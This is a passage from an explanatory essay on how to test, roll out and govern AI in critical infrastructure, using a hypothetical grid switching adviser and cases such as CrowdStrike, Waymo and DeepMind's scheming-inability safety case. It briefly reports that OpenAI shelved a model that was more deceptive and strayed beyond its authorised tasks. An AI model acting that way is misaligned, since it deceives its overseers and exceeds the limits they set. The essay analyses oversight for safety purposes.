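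Butler and Finelli were pessimistic about systems that receive many inputs a second. But they calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system with one input a day meets even the one-in-a-billion target, if each test took a tenth of a second. The adviser also receives few inputs. At a tenth of a second each, 30,000 simulated recommendations would take 50 minutes. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually need longer to produce an answer, and that a person or program must also check whether each answer is right. Even at 30 seconds each, the test would take less than 11 days, so the company could repeat it for every quarterly update.

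Simulation saves time, but the company has to trust the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the method of checking answers could be trusted. For the heatwave, the company has to think of simulating conditions it has never recorded. The simulator then has to be accurate in those conditions.

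*TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator for testing driverless cars that estimates crash rates and searches for unforeseen dangers. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning software of Autoware Universe, a self-driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. This shows that simulation can quickly expose a bad planner, but it is weaker evidence that simulation can certify a good one. A planner as safe as a person would crash only about once in 540,000 miles, and at that rate small errors in the simulator would matter much more. The test also gave the planner perfect information about surrounding traffic, so it left out mistakes in perception.

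For small components, engineers can sometimes replace testing with mathematical proof. For example, they might prove that the shield never approves a recommendation if its own calculation puts any line above 95 percent of its limit. The proof would cover every possible input, including heatwaves nobody anticipated. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system to make them possible, which is a good reason to keep the shield small and separate from the adviser.

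A proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, so it can't rule out errors in the shield's model of the grid. Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini regretted that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and engineers can raise it by choosing designs that are easy to test and prove. They thought that when the evidence falls short of the requirement, people should do without the system, deploy it with limited confidence, or openly accept a weaker requirement at first.

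### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Before a company can calculate how many tests it needs, it has to define the system, what counts as a failure and how rare failures must be. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined whether one of the best-known AI safety cases does this. Google DeepMind published the case in 2025 to argue that its Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case.

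They found that the document did not clearly define whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. The document applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The grid company's safety case would have the same problem if it left unclear whether the adviser included the shield, and whether it served one control room or 50.

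The document didn't define severe harm either, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also found that the safety case had no numerical risk target and no link between its evaluations and specific safety requirements or levels of statistical confidence. This is the most serious gap for judging whether the testing was sufficient, because without a target nobody can say whether 100 tests would be enough or 100,000. Google DeepMind also did not estimate the risk that remained after its safeguards. It expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but gave no measurable sign that the case had stopped applying.

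Barrett and colleagues judged the document by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They worked mainly from published material, so the company may have some of the missing analysis. They praised the document as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. That is fair to Google DeepMind, but it implies that most other developers' cases would do no better.

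Their broader conclusion resembles the one from 1993. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, they argued that tests of a model's behaviour cannot by themselves justify deployment where failure would be very damaging. They also wanted evidence about how the developer works, which a utility could request from its supplier.

### Writing the assumptions down

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed a rule that would expose many of these gaps. Developers who rely on evaluations would have to publish a list of the assumptions behind them and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the experts found them inadequate, developers would have to stop developing a high-risk system, as they would if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger.

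Barnett and Thiergart were concerned with catastrophic risks from frontier models, and some of their assumptions, such as that evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do, matter little for a switching adviser. Their question about proxy tasks matters a great deal. Evaluators usually test a model on a stand-in for the dangerous task, and the result is useful only if performance on the stand-in predicts performance on the real task. Testing the adviser in a simulated heatwave is likewise useful only if its performance there predicts its performance in a real one.

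The grid company's list for its claim of one error in 10,000 might include the assumption that operators notice every dangerous recommendation. Engineers could test this assumption by recalculating a random sample of 500 past recommendations with power-flow software. If they found even one dangerous recommendation that nobody had reported, the record would no longer be clean. The list might also include the date of the last update and the number of test afternoons for each combination of temperature and outages. An outside engineer could check most of the list in a few days.

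The proposal could be too strict if officials applied it literally. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think developers cannot yet justify many of the assumptions behind evaluations of frontier models, so enforcing the rule would halt much AI development. They accept that outcome for dangerous systems. A milder option for a utility is to leave the adviser in shadow mode, where it keeps producing evidence, until someone justifies the missing assumption.

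But a list can't contain an assumption that nobody has noticed. Before the heatwave, the company would have had no particular reason to write down that the sea breeze always cools the neighbouring district. An outside reviewer might have asked why the route always had room on hot afternoons, but 30,000 safe recommendations would not have prompted anyone to ask.

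## Whether rollouts and fallbacks catch failures in time

If nobody asks about the sea breeze, the adviser will go into use with its flaw. The city may still avoid a blackout, because a pilot at a few sites might reveal the flaw while little depends on the adviser, or an operator might reject the bad recommendation. Both safeguards work well against some faults and badly against others, and the heatwave flaw is hard for either to catch.

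### What a pilot can reveal

Suppose 100 grid companies plan to use the same adviser, and it has a fault that appears at any one site on about one day in 1,000. A pilot at *s* sites lasting *d* days covers *s* × *d* site-days. The chance that the fault appears at least once is

1 − 0.999^(*s* × *d*).

A pilot at ten sites for 30 days gives 300 site-days and a 26 percent chance that the fault appears. A hundred sites over the same 30 days give 3,000 site-days and a 95 percent chance, as would ten sites over 300 days. Staff also have to notice the fault when it appears. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of catching it is 14 percent in the small pilot and 78 percent in the large one.

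This arithmetic assumes that the fault occurs independently at each site. Suppose instead that it appears only in a heatwave, which comes on one day in 1,000 and covers all 100 sites at once. A rollout to 100 sites is then no more likely to reveal the fault than a rollout to one.

| | Fault strikes sites separately | Heatwave triggers the fault everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 10 sites reveal it in 30 days | 26% | 3% |
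| Chance that 100 sites reveal it in 30 days | 95% | 3% |
| Average number of failures at 100 sites in 30 days | 3 | 3 |
| Sites that fail on the day it first appears | Usually 1 | All 100 |

The pilot would have to run for about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, to have a 95 percent chance of exposing the heatwave fault. A 30-day pilot in March would have almost no chance of exposing it.

Spreading the sites out helps. If the 100 sites lay in ten regions with independent heatwaves, a 30-day pilot would have the same 26 percent chance as ten separate sites, and the first heatwave would reach ten companies instead of 100. But the companies would have to choose pilot sites for their weather, and a vendor is more likely to choose the customers keenest to start.

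### The CrowdStrike update

A staged rollout does much better against a fault that appears as soon as the software runs. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many of them ran critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the update grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking.

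The faulty file held rules for spotting suspicious behaviour, which were separate from the machine-learning models in CrowdStrike's product, so AI did not cause the failure. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of rule had 21 fields, but the program that read the rules supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In every test, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a specific match in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

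CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the success of four earlier releases of the same type of rule among the company's reasons for trusting the new one. But none of the four had used the 21st field, so their success gave no evidence about whether a rule that used it would work.

CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The rule updates skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair machines that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand, and it took ten days for about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online.

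If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. After the crashes, it began sending new rules to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, waiting after each step to look for problems. Customers can now decide when and where to accept the rules. CrowdStrike also added a check that stops the program from reading a value that isn't there.

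Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had the same gap. It released software gradually, but changes to settings and data files could reach its whole network almost instantly. It had two global outages in late 2025. The first lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected roughly 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). The first began with a bad data file for a machine-learning model that detects automated visitors. Cloudflare now releases most setting and data-file changes gradually too, and a system that can't read a new file keeps using the old one.

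Both companies had a staged rollout, but each also had a faster route that bypassed it, and the failure came from a change sent by that route. A grid company should therefore ask its vendor which changes bypass the deployment gates. The vendor might put the adviser's model through every stage but update the adviser's table of line limits overnight, and a wrong limit could cause the same overload as a wrong model. Speed is valuable for security rules because customers stay exposed to a new attack while they wait, but it is hard to see why a table of line limits couldn't wait a week.

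### Operators who receive bad advice

When a pilot rollout misses a fault, the next safeguard is the operator, who can refuse the system's advice. Automation bias weakens this safeguard because an operator may follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no warning (an error of omission). Relying too heavily on automation can produce both kinds of error, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. In the heatwave, sending 140 megawatts through the neighbouring district would be an error of commission, while missing an overloaded line because the adviser raised no alarm would be an error of omission.

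The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
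|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures don't transfer directly to a control room, because the suggestions were wrong 30 percent of the time, which no utility would accept, and no real patients depended on the radiologists' answers. A more accurate advisory system might help or hurt, since operators would see fewer bad recommendations but have more reason to trust each one.

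*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified images made of dark and light cells, either unaided or with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The recommendations were wrong for images with 60 percent dark cells, and participants who received them misclassified 32 to 35 percent of those images, compared with 4 percent for unaided participants. The same assisted participants did better than unaided ones on a very similar task, classifying images with 40 percent dark cells, where the recommendations were right. They misclassified 3 to 5 percent of those images, compared with 13 percent for unaided participants.

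The bias also lasted. In a second phase, participants who had worked with the system misclassified 24 percent of the images on which it had misled them, compared with 6 percent for those who had worked alone. Participants whom the researchers had warned that AI can make mistakes misclassified 15 percent. A warning takes little effort and is evidently worth giving, but it removed only about half of the excess errors.

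Other studies found weaker effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 percent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Grid operators are experts doing their own job, so they may be less likely than most experimental subjects to follow bad advice, although the radiologists were experts too.

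A grid company doesn't have to settle this debate, because it can measure its own operators. A study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten past patient cases supports this approach (Labroots, *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong*, 2025). The researchers say that the nurses did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that lack of effort was not the reason (AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*). They concluded that a good AI system and brief training are not enough. They want organisations to test people and algorithms together, including on cases where the algorithm performs badly (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025).

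The company could plant 30 dangerous recommendations among several hundred ordinary ones in its training simulator. If operators rejected all 30, the rule of three would suggest that they miss fewer than one in ten under those conditions. They would probably do worse on a real shift, when nobody has told them to expect dangerous recommendations.

### Losing the skill to take over

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people often struggle to take over from machines. Automation does the routine work that kept them in practice and leaves them the cases it can't handle, which are usually the hardest.

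The adviser shows how large the effect could be. Suppose five teams of operators share the control room's 20 switching decisions a day. Before the company bought the adviser, each team made about 1,460 decisions a year itself. Now each team mostly reviews recommendations and practises without the adviser in two drills a year. If one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous, each team will see one about every seven years. Improving the adviser makes this problem worse, because a team that sees a dangerous recommendation every 20 years has even less practice at spotting one.

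*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* tested AI support in a simulated industrial control room, which is a closer match to the grid than any hospital study. The support improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but operators could also become too dependent on its guidance and lose awareness of what was happening in the plant. Both findings matter to a utility, because operators with a lower workload make fewer slips in normal operation but may understand the plant less well when the AI fails.

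An AI adviser may preserve more of the operators' judgement if it offers several plans instead of a single answer to approve, because operators must at least compare the plans to choose one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) discusses GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to give decision support in a real grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving congestion. Comparing them would still fail in the heatwave if every plan relied on the same false assumption about the neighbouring route.

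Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress, information overload and cognitive bias degrade human decisions in a crisis, just when AI is likely to meet conditions outside its assumptions. An AI adviser and the operator who checks it can therefore become less reliable at the same time. Over the longer term, Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour and leave fewer opportunities for anyone to step in. If a utility cuts its shifts from six operators to four because the adviser saves work, it has a third fewer people to take over when the adviser fails.

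### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests.

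Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual volume, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It has not disclosed how many requests arrived at once, the figure most needed to judge how far short the remote staff fell.

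The filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. News reports and the city's transport agency appear to have counted stops as cars when they described more than 1,500 stalled cars, since barely half that many Waymos were in the area.

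KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's dispatchers called the line 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

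This is a common-mode failure. Stopping to request help is a sensible fallback when one car, or ten in different parts of the city, meets a situation it can't handle. It fails when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason in the same hour. Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so freeing one could require moving another first. Remote assistance that handles each car as a separate problem is poorly suited to that.

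KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. That could be enough on nearly every day but far too few in a power cut, as a calculation with otherwise invented figures shows. Suppose each car requests help once an hour, at random, and each request takes one operator one minute. About 50 requests arrive in an average minute, and more than 70 arrive in only about three minutes out of 1,000. If a power cut then causes 400 cars to request help in the same minute, the last one waits almost six minutes and holds up the traffic behind it.

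The rollout may have hidden the problem. Waymo introduced the confirmation step early in its deployment, when it had few cars, and found that the step worked during smaller outages. Each expansion of the fleet added cars that might all ask for help together, but the shortage of help would show only in a large power cut. A staged rollout tests the AI system at each step, but not the shared fallback at full load unless somebody arranges for that. The vendor of the grid adviser could have the same problem with its support line, which might serve 50 utilities well until a heatwave makes them all call at once.

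Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The company has improved how it staffs major incidents, though at a city hearing in March it would not say how many people it had added. From July 2026, a state law required it to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds.

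These changes address dark signals, but other shared events have stopped the cars since. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of the cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). These events show that fixing one shared trigger leaves others in place, though they don't show that the cars cope worse than human drivers, who also get stuck in crowds and floods.

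### Fallbacks that need what has failed

Waymo's remote operators still had power during the outage but faced too much demand. A fallback can also fail because it relies on the service that has broken down. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage across its network could block the tools its engineers needed to repair it. The company had emergency routes around such a block, but they gave only a handful of people limited access. It has since built backup routes for 18 key services, and in April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using them.

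A grid company has more of these circular dependencies than most companies, because nearly everything else needs electricity. Before the heatwave, the company could list what each fallback requires and how a blackout would affect it.

| Fallback | What it needs | What could go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators plan the switching themselves | Recent practice and a full shift | The adviser has been doing this work for two years | Run one shift a week without the adviser |
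| Crews switch breakers by hand | Open roads and working radios | Dark signals jam the roads | Send crews to key substations the evening before |
| A neighbouring company sends power | Spare capacity next door | The neighbour has the same heatwave | Ask for the neighbour's forecast, not last summer's figures |
| The vendor diagnoses the fault | Engineers who are free and a data link | Every customer calls at once | Keep an earlier approved version on site |

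(The entries are illustrative.) Most of the precautions take few resources. The weekly shift without the adviser is probably the hardest to keep up, because it reduces efficiency somewhat every week and shows no benefit until an emergency. Keeping an earlier version on site protects the company only against faults that version doesn't have, and a flaw in the ten years of records would affect both versions.

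Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise in the AI supply chain, such as a tampered model or update, can create a common-mode risk across otherwise unrelated organisations. Two neighbouring utilities might each count on the other for emergency power while both rely on AI advisers built on the same model, and neither would discover the shared dependence by examining only its own control room.

### Speed, reach and recovery

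A safeguard can contain a failure only if the company notices the problem, decides what to do and brings the fallback into use before serious harm occurs. If the adviser's estimates drift slowly, daily comparison with the meters can reveal the error within weeks, and serious harm is unlikely in that time. Rollouts and fallbacks handle that kind of failure well. They work poorly when harm is almost immediate. Each computer that received CrowdStrike's faulty rule soon crashed, so the 78 minutes the company took to withdraw it was far too long.

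When a failure is too fast to stop, the company can still limit how far it reaches by releasing the update to one district first. This works even if the update fails within a second, as long as the rest of the grid can survive losing that district and the failure appears before the update is released elsewhere. A flaw that only causes failures in extreme heat can go unnoticed while the update is released to every district in mild weather, then affect all of them on the same hot afternoon.

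The benefit of reversing a change is easy to overestimate. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file, but that didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. An operator who has sent too much power through the neighbouring district can reopen the breaker, but this only works before protective equipment disconnects the route and the load shifts to the city lines. After that, restoring power may take hours.

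A failure caused by the heatwave flaw would be fast, widespread and only partly reversible, so a company that waits for the adviser to fail before acting will probably act too late. But the company can see the triggering conditions in the forecast and the outage list, so it can blank the adviser's screen the evening before, call in extra operators and work out which districts to cut. That gives it most of a day to prepare instead of a few minutes. A fault on a third line at the height of an ordinary summer would come without warning, and the city would then depend on the runtime shield and whoever was on shift.

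## Who decides whether a system may be used

Before that summer, somebody has to decide whether the shield and the people on shift are good enough for the adviser to go into use. The developer, the grid company or a regulator could make that decision. Each knows things the others don't and gains something different from approving the adviser.

### What each party knows and what it stands to gain

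The developer knows the adviser's training data and test results, while the grid company knows its lines, its weather, and how its operators cope at the end of a long shift. A regulator usually knows less than either about a particular system, but it can order both to hand over documents, and it may have seen the same fault at another utility.

The developer and the company together know enough to decide whether a system may be used, but other people would bear most of the losses from a blackout. The earlier calculation about waiting shows how much this can distort a decision. Its threshold for waiting, *B* / (*L* + *B*), depends on what the person deciding gains from a year's use (*B*) and loses in a blackout (*L*). The figures for the city are the same as before, and the others are also invented.

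| Who decides | Gain from a year's use | Loss from a blackout | Refuses if the chance of a serious flaw is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $10 million in fees | $200 million, which is all it has | 4.8% |
| Grid company | $15 million in savings | $1 billion in damages and penalties | 1.5% |
| Someone acting for the whole city | $40 million | $5 billion | 0.8% |
| Regulator who gets all the blame for a blackout and a tenth of the credit for good service | $4 million | $5 billion | 0.08% |

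If engineers estimate a 1 percent chance of a flaw, the developer and the company both want to go ahead, although the city would be better off waiting. At 0.5 percent, the city would be better off going ahead, but the regulator refuses. Compulsory insurance would bring the developer's risk threshold closer to the city's, and a duty to publish the losses from each delay might bring the regulator's closer too.

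Regulators can also be too lenient. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal procedures carried on as usual. So giving the decision to a public body helps only if that body wants to find problems and has the staff to do it.

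### How AI companies decide on a release

The largest AI companies have written frameworks for deciding when to release a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is fairly typical. The company tests each new model for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. If the model reaches the framework's "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

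According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which report a model's abilities and risks. Publication lets outsiders criticise a decision but gives them no part in making it. Kierans and colleagues observe that the companies themselves, or evaluators they hire, do most of the checking of safety claims, while competition rewards companies that spend less time on it.

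These internal gates do sometimes block a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A utility would want to know about the second fault before connecting such a model to its systems.

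OpenAI gave up a product launch in a very competitive market when it made this decision, which is good evidence that a company's own gate can work. It is weaker evidence that the gate will work next time, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and customers have to trust OpenAI's judgement that it was enough of an improvement.

A company that sets its own deployment gate can also change it, as Anthropic did. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

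That argument could well be correct. A pause by one company does little good if its customers move to a less careful rival. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and it gets stronger as the race gets closer, which is when a commitment to pause would matter most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a statement of intent, and the company itself would judge whether the condition had been met.

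### Why a model's release says little about a control room

An AI company's decision to release a model, even if made honestly, does not establish that a grid company can use it safely. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $5 billion blackout falls far below that threshold. A model could pass every test in the framework and still recommend sending 140 megawatts down a route that can carry only 80, because nobody at the AI company had reason to test it on that route.

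In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type and use, and there is no standard assessment for a generic vehicle. Tests of general abilities don't identify the hazards of one application, so they can't show that a system is safe for it. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Their paper is mainly about military systems, but the point applies just as well to a substation.

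Many control-room tools don't pass through these gates. The invented adviser probably needed far too little computing power for its maker to count as a frontier developer under California's law, so the maker has no legal duty there to publish a safety framework. If the developer instead builds the adviser on a frontier model, the AI company's gate covers the underlying model, but only the developer and the utility examine the adviser itself.

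### Permission in advance at a British nuclear site

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) comes closest to having the power to decide whether AI may be used in a working plant. The standard conditions of a nuclear site licence require the operator to control changes to its plant and sort them by their importance to safety. ONR can require the operator to get its permission before making the most important changes. These rules would cover an AI system that could affect a reactor, just as they cover a new pump or valve. A system that sorted office paperwork probably wouldn't need ONR's permission.

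ONR is still working out what evidence it should expect. It commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to study how existing regulation could allow AI in operations that affect nuclear material. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) finds that AI systems generally lack a specification of what they should do, which makes hazards hard to analyse and limits what testing can achieve. It therefore recommends studying the whole installation, including its operators, before studying the AI component. The operators would need to recognise symptoms of AI failure as they emerge.

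A system that keeps learning while in use can change its behaviour after approval, so the operator would have to show that every possible change is safe. Adelard thinks this is likely to be infeasible in most cases and mostly assumes models that stop learning before deployment. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has proposed a national platform for grid operators that would keep evolving in use, and the platform might not pass a gate based on this judgement.

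Adelard also expects off-the-shelf products to increasingly contain code written by language models. An operator could then install AI-written software without knowing it, and a rule that applies only to "AI systems" would not cover that software. British licence conditions avoid this problem because they cover any change that matters to safety, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

This approach is slow. Adelard first reviewed nuclear regulation for ONR in 2020. ONR helped to fund a trial in 2023 that developed example safety cases for AI, and in September 2024 it published joint principles with the Canadian and American nuclear regulators. In 2026 Adelard was still updating its route map. This pace may be tolerable at a nuclear site, where an operator can usually continue with its existing equipment. It is harder to defend for a grid that has too few operators and expects a heatwave.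 Most electricity regulators also lack ONR's engineering staff and its powers over individual changes.

### Reports after the fact in New York

New York's Public Service Commission has taken a much lighter approach. Its order of 17 September requires utilities to disclose their AI policies, procedures and inventory of uses, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive. The order defines AI to include systems that make recommendations, so the switching adviser would have to appear in the inventory even though it can't operate a breaker.

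The first filings were due in mid-November under the 60-day deadline. The News International describes the order as one of the first of its kind in the United States. It quotes Dennis DiBari, a state official, who called AI in critical infrastructure a threat that didn't exist a few years ago.

Under the order, utilities report what they are doing but don't need the commission's approval first. A company could install the adviser in January, report it in the spring and face the heatwave in July. The report would help only if someone at the commission read the entry, noticed that the records contained no hot days with two lines out, and asked about it before July. They could easily miss the entry in an inventory of several hundred uses.

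Reports to the commission can still reveal risks shared across plants, which a gate at a single plant can't. If eight utilities list advisers built on the same model, the commission may be the first to notice that all eight could fail together. It would need to ask for the name and version of each underlying model, because the type of model alone wouldn't reveal a shared supplier.

### Europe's duties for safety components

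Kierans and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act classifies systems as "high-risk" mainly by what they are for, and that a separate category covers general-purpose models that could cause widespread harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations could cause such harm. The high-risk list includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

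The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the system so people can oversee it. Companies that use the system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to watch it. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must tell the authorities within two days of learning of it.

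These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market when the duties take effect is generally exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. Developers therefore have some reason to sell an advisory system before that date and avoid major improvements afterwards, which is a bad incentive if the system is brittle.

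The Act requires the developer of a system for this kind of infrastructure to assess and register it before selling it. The developer carries out the assessment itself, and no outside body has to agree that the system is safe. The Act is stricter than New York's order because a false assessment can bring penalties, but it still leaves the decision to the developer.

It is also unclear whether the Act would cover the switching adviser. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A lawyer could argue that the adviser is a safety component because it protects lines from overload, or that it isn't because it only helps operators find spare capacity. The runtime shield is much more obviously a safety component, but it runs an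 ordinary power-flow calculation and so probably isn't AI, which means the Act's high-risk rules could cover neither system.

### State laws and the standard of reasonable care

Montana has one of the few American state laws written for AI that controls infrastructure. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits government restrictions on computing, but it also requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, to develop a risk management policy based on recognised standards. The company may write the policy after deploying the system. A system that only makes recommendations might not count as controlling the infrastructure.

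Other state laws cover the most powerful models. Amodei lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and describes all three as transparency legislation. They would help a utility learn about a frontier model that its adviser is built on, but they don't cover the adviser's use in a control room.

| Rule | What must happen before use | What must happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
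| British nuclear site licence | The operator justifies the change; ONR can require its permission for the most important ones | Continued control of changes, and inspection |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | The developer assesses and registers its own system | Monitoring, logs and incident reports |
| New York utility order | Nothing | An inventory, then reports twice a year |
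| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Nothing | A risk management policy |
| California and New York frontier-model laws | The developer publishes its framework and system card | Incident reports |

Only the rules in the first row let a public body block a system before it is used. The table omits the guidance from CISA and its partners because that guidance is voluntary.

Voluntary guidance can acquire some legal force after an accident. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court found the owner negligent because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court might reason similarly about a utility that ignored CISA's advice not to let AI control equipment without a person's approval, even if every other utility ignored it too.

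The threat of a lawsuit is weaker for electric companies than for tugboat owners. New York courts have generally allowed customers to recover their losses from a blackout only if the electric company was grossly negligent. A company that bought a well-reviewed AI adviser and tested it for a summer would probably not be found grossly negligent, in which case a family that lost its cooling would bear its own losses.

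### The argument over a federal gate

Most of the argument in Washington is about frontier models. In November 2026 Amodei proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

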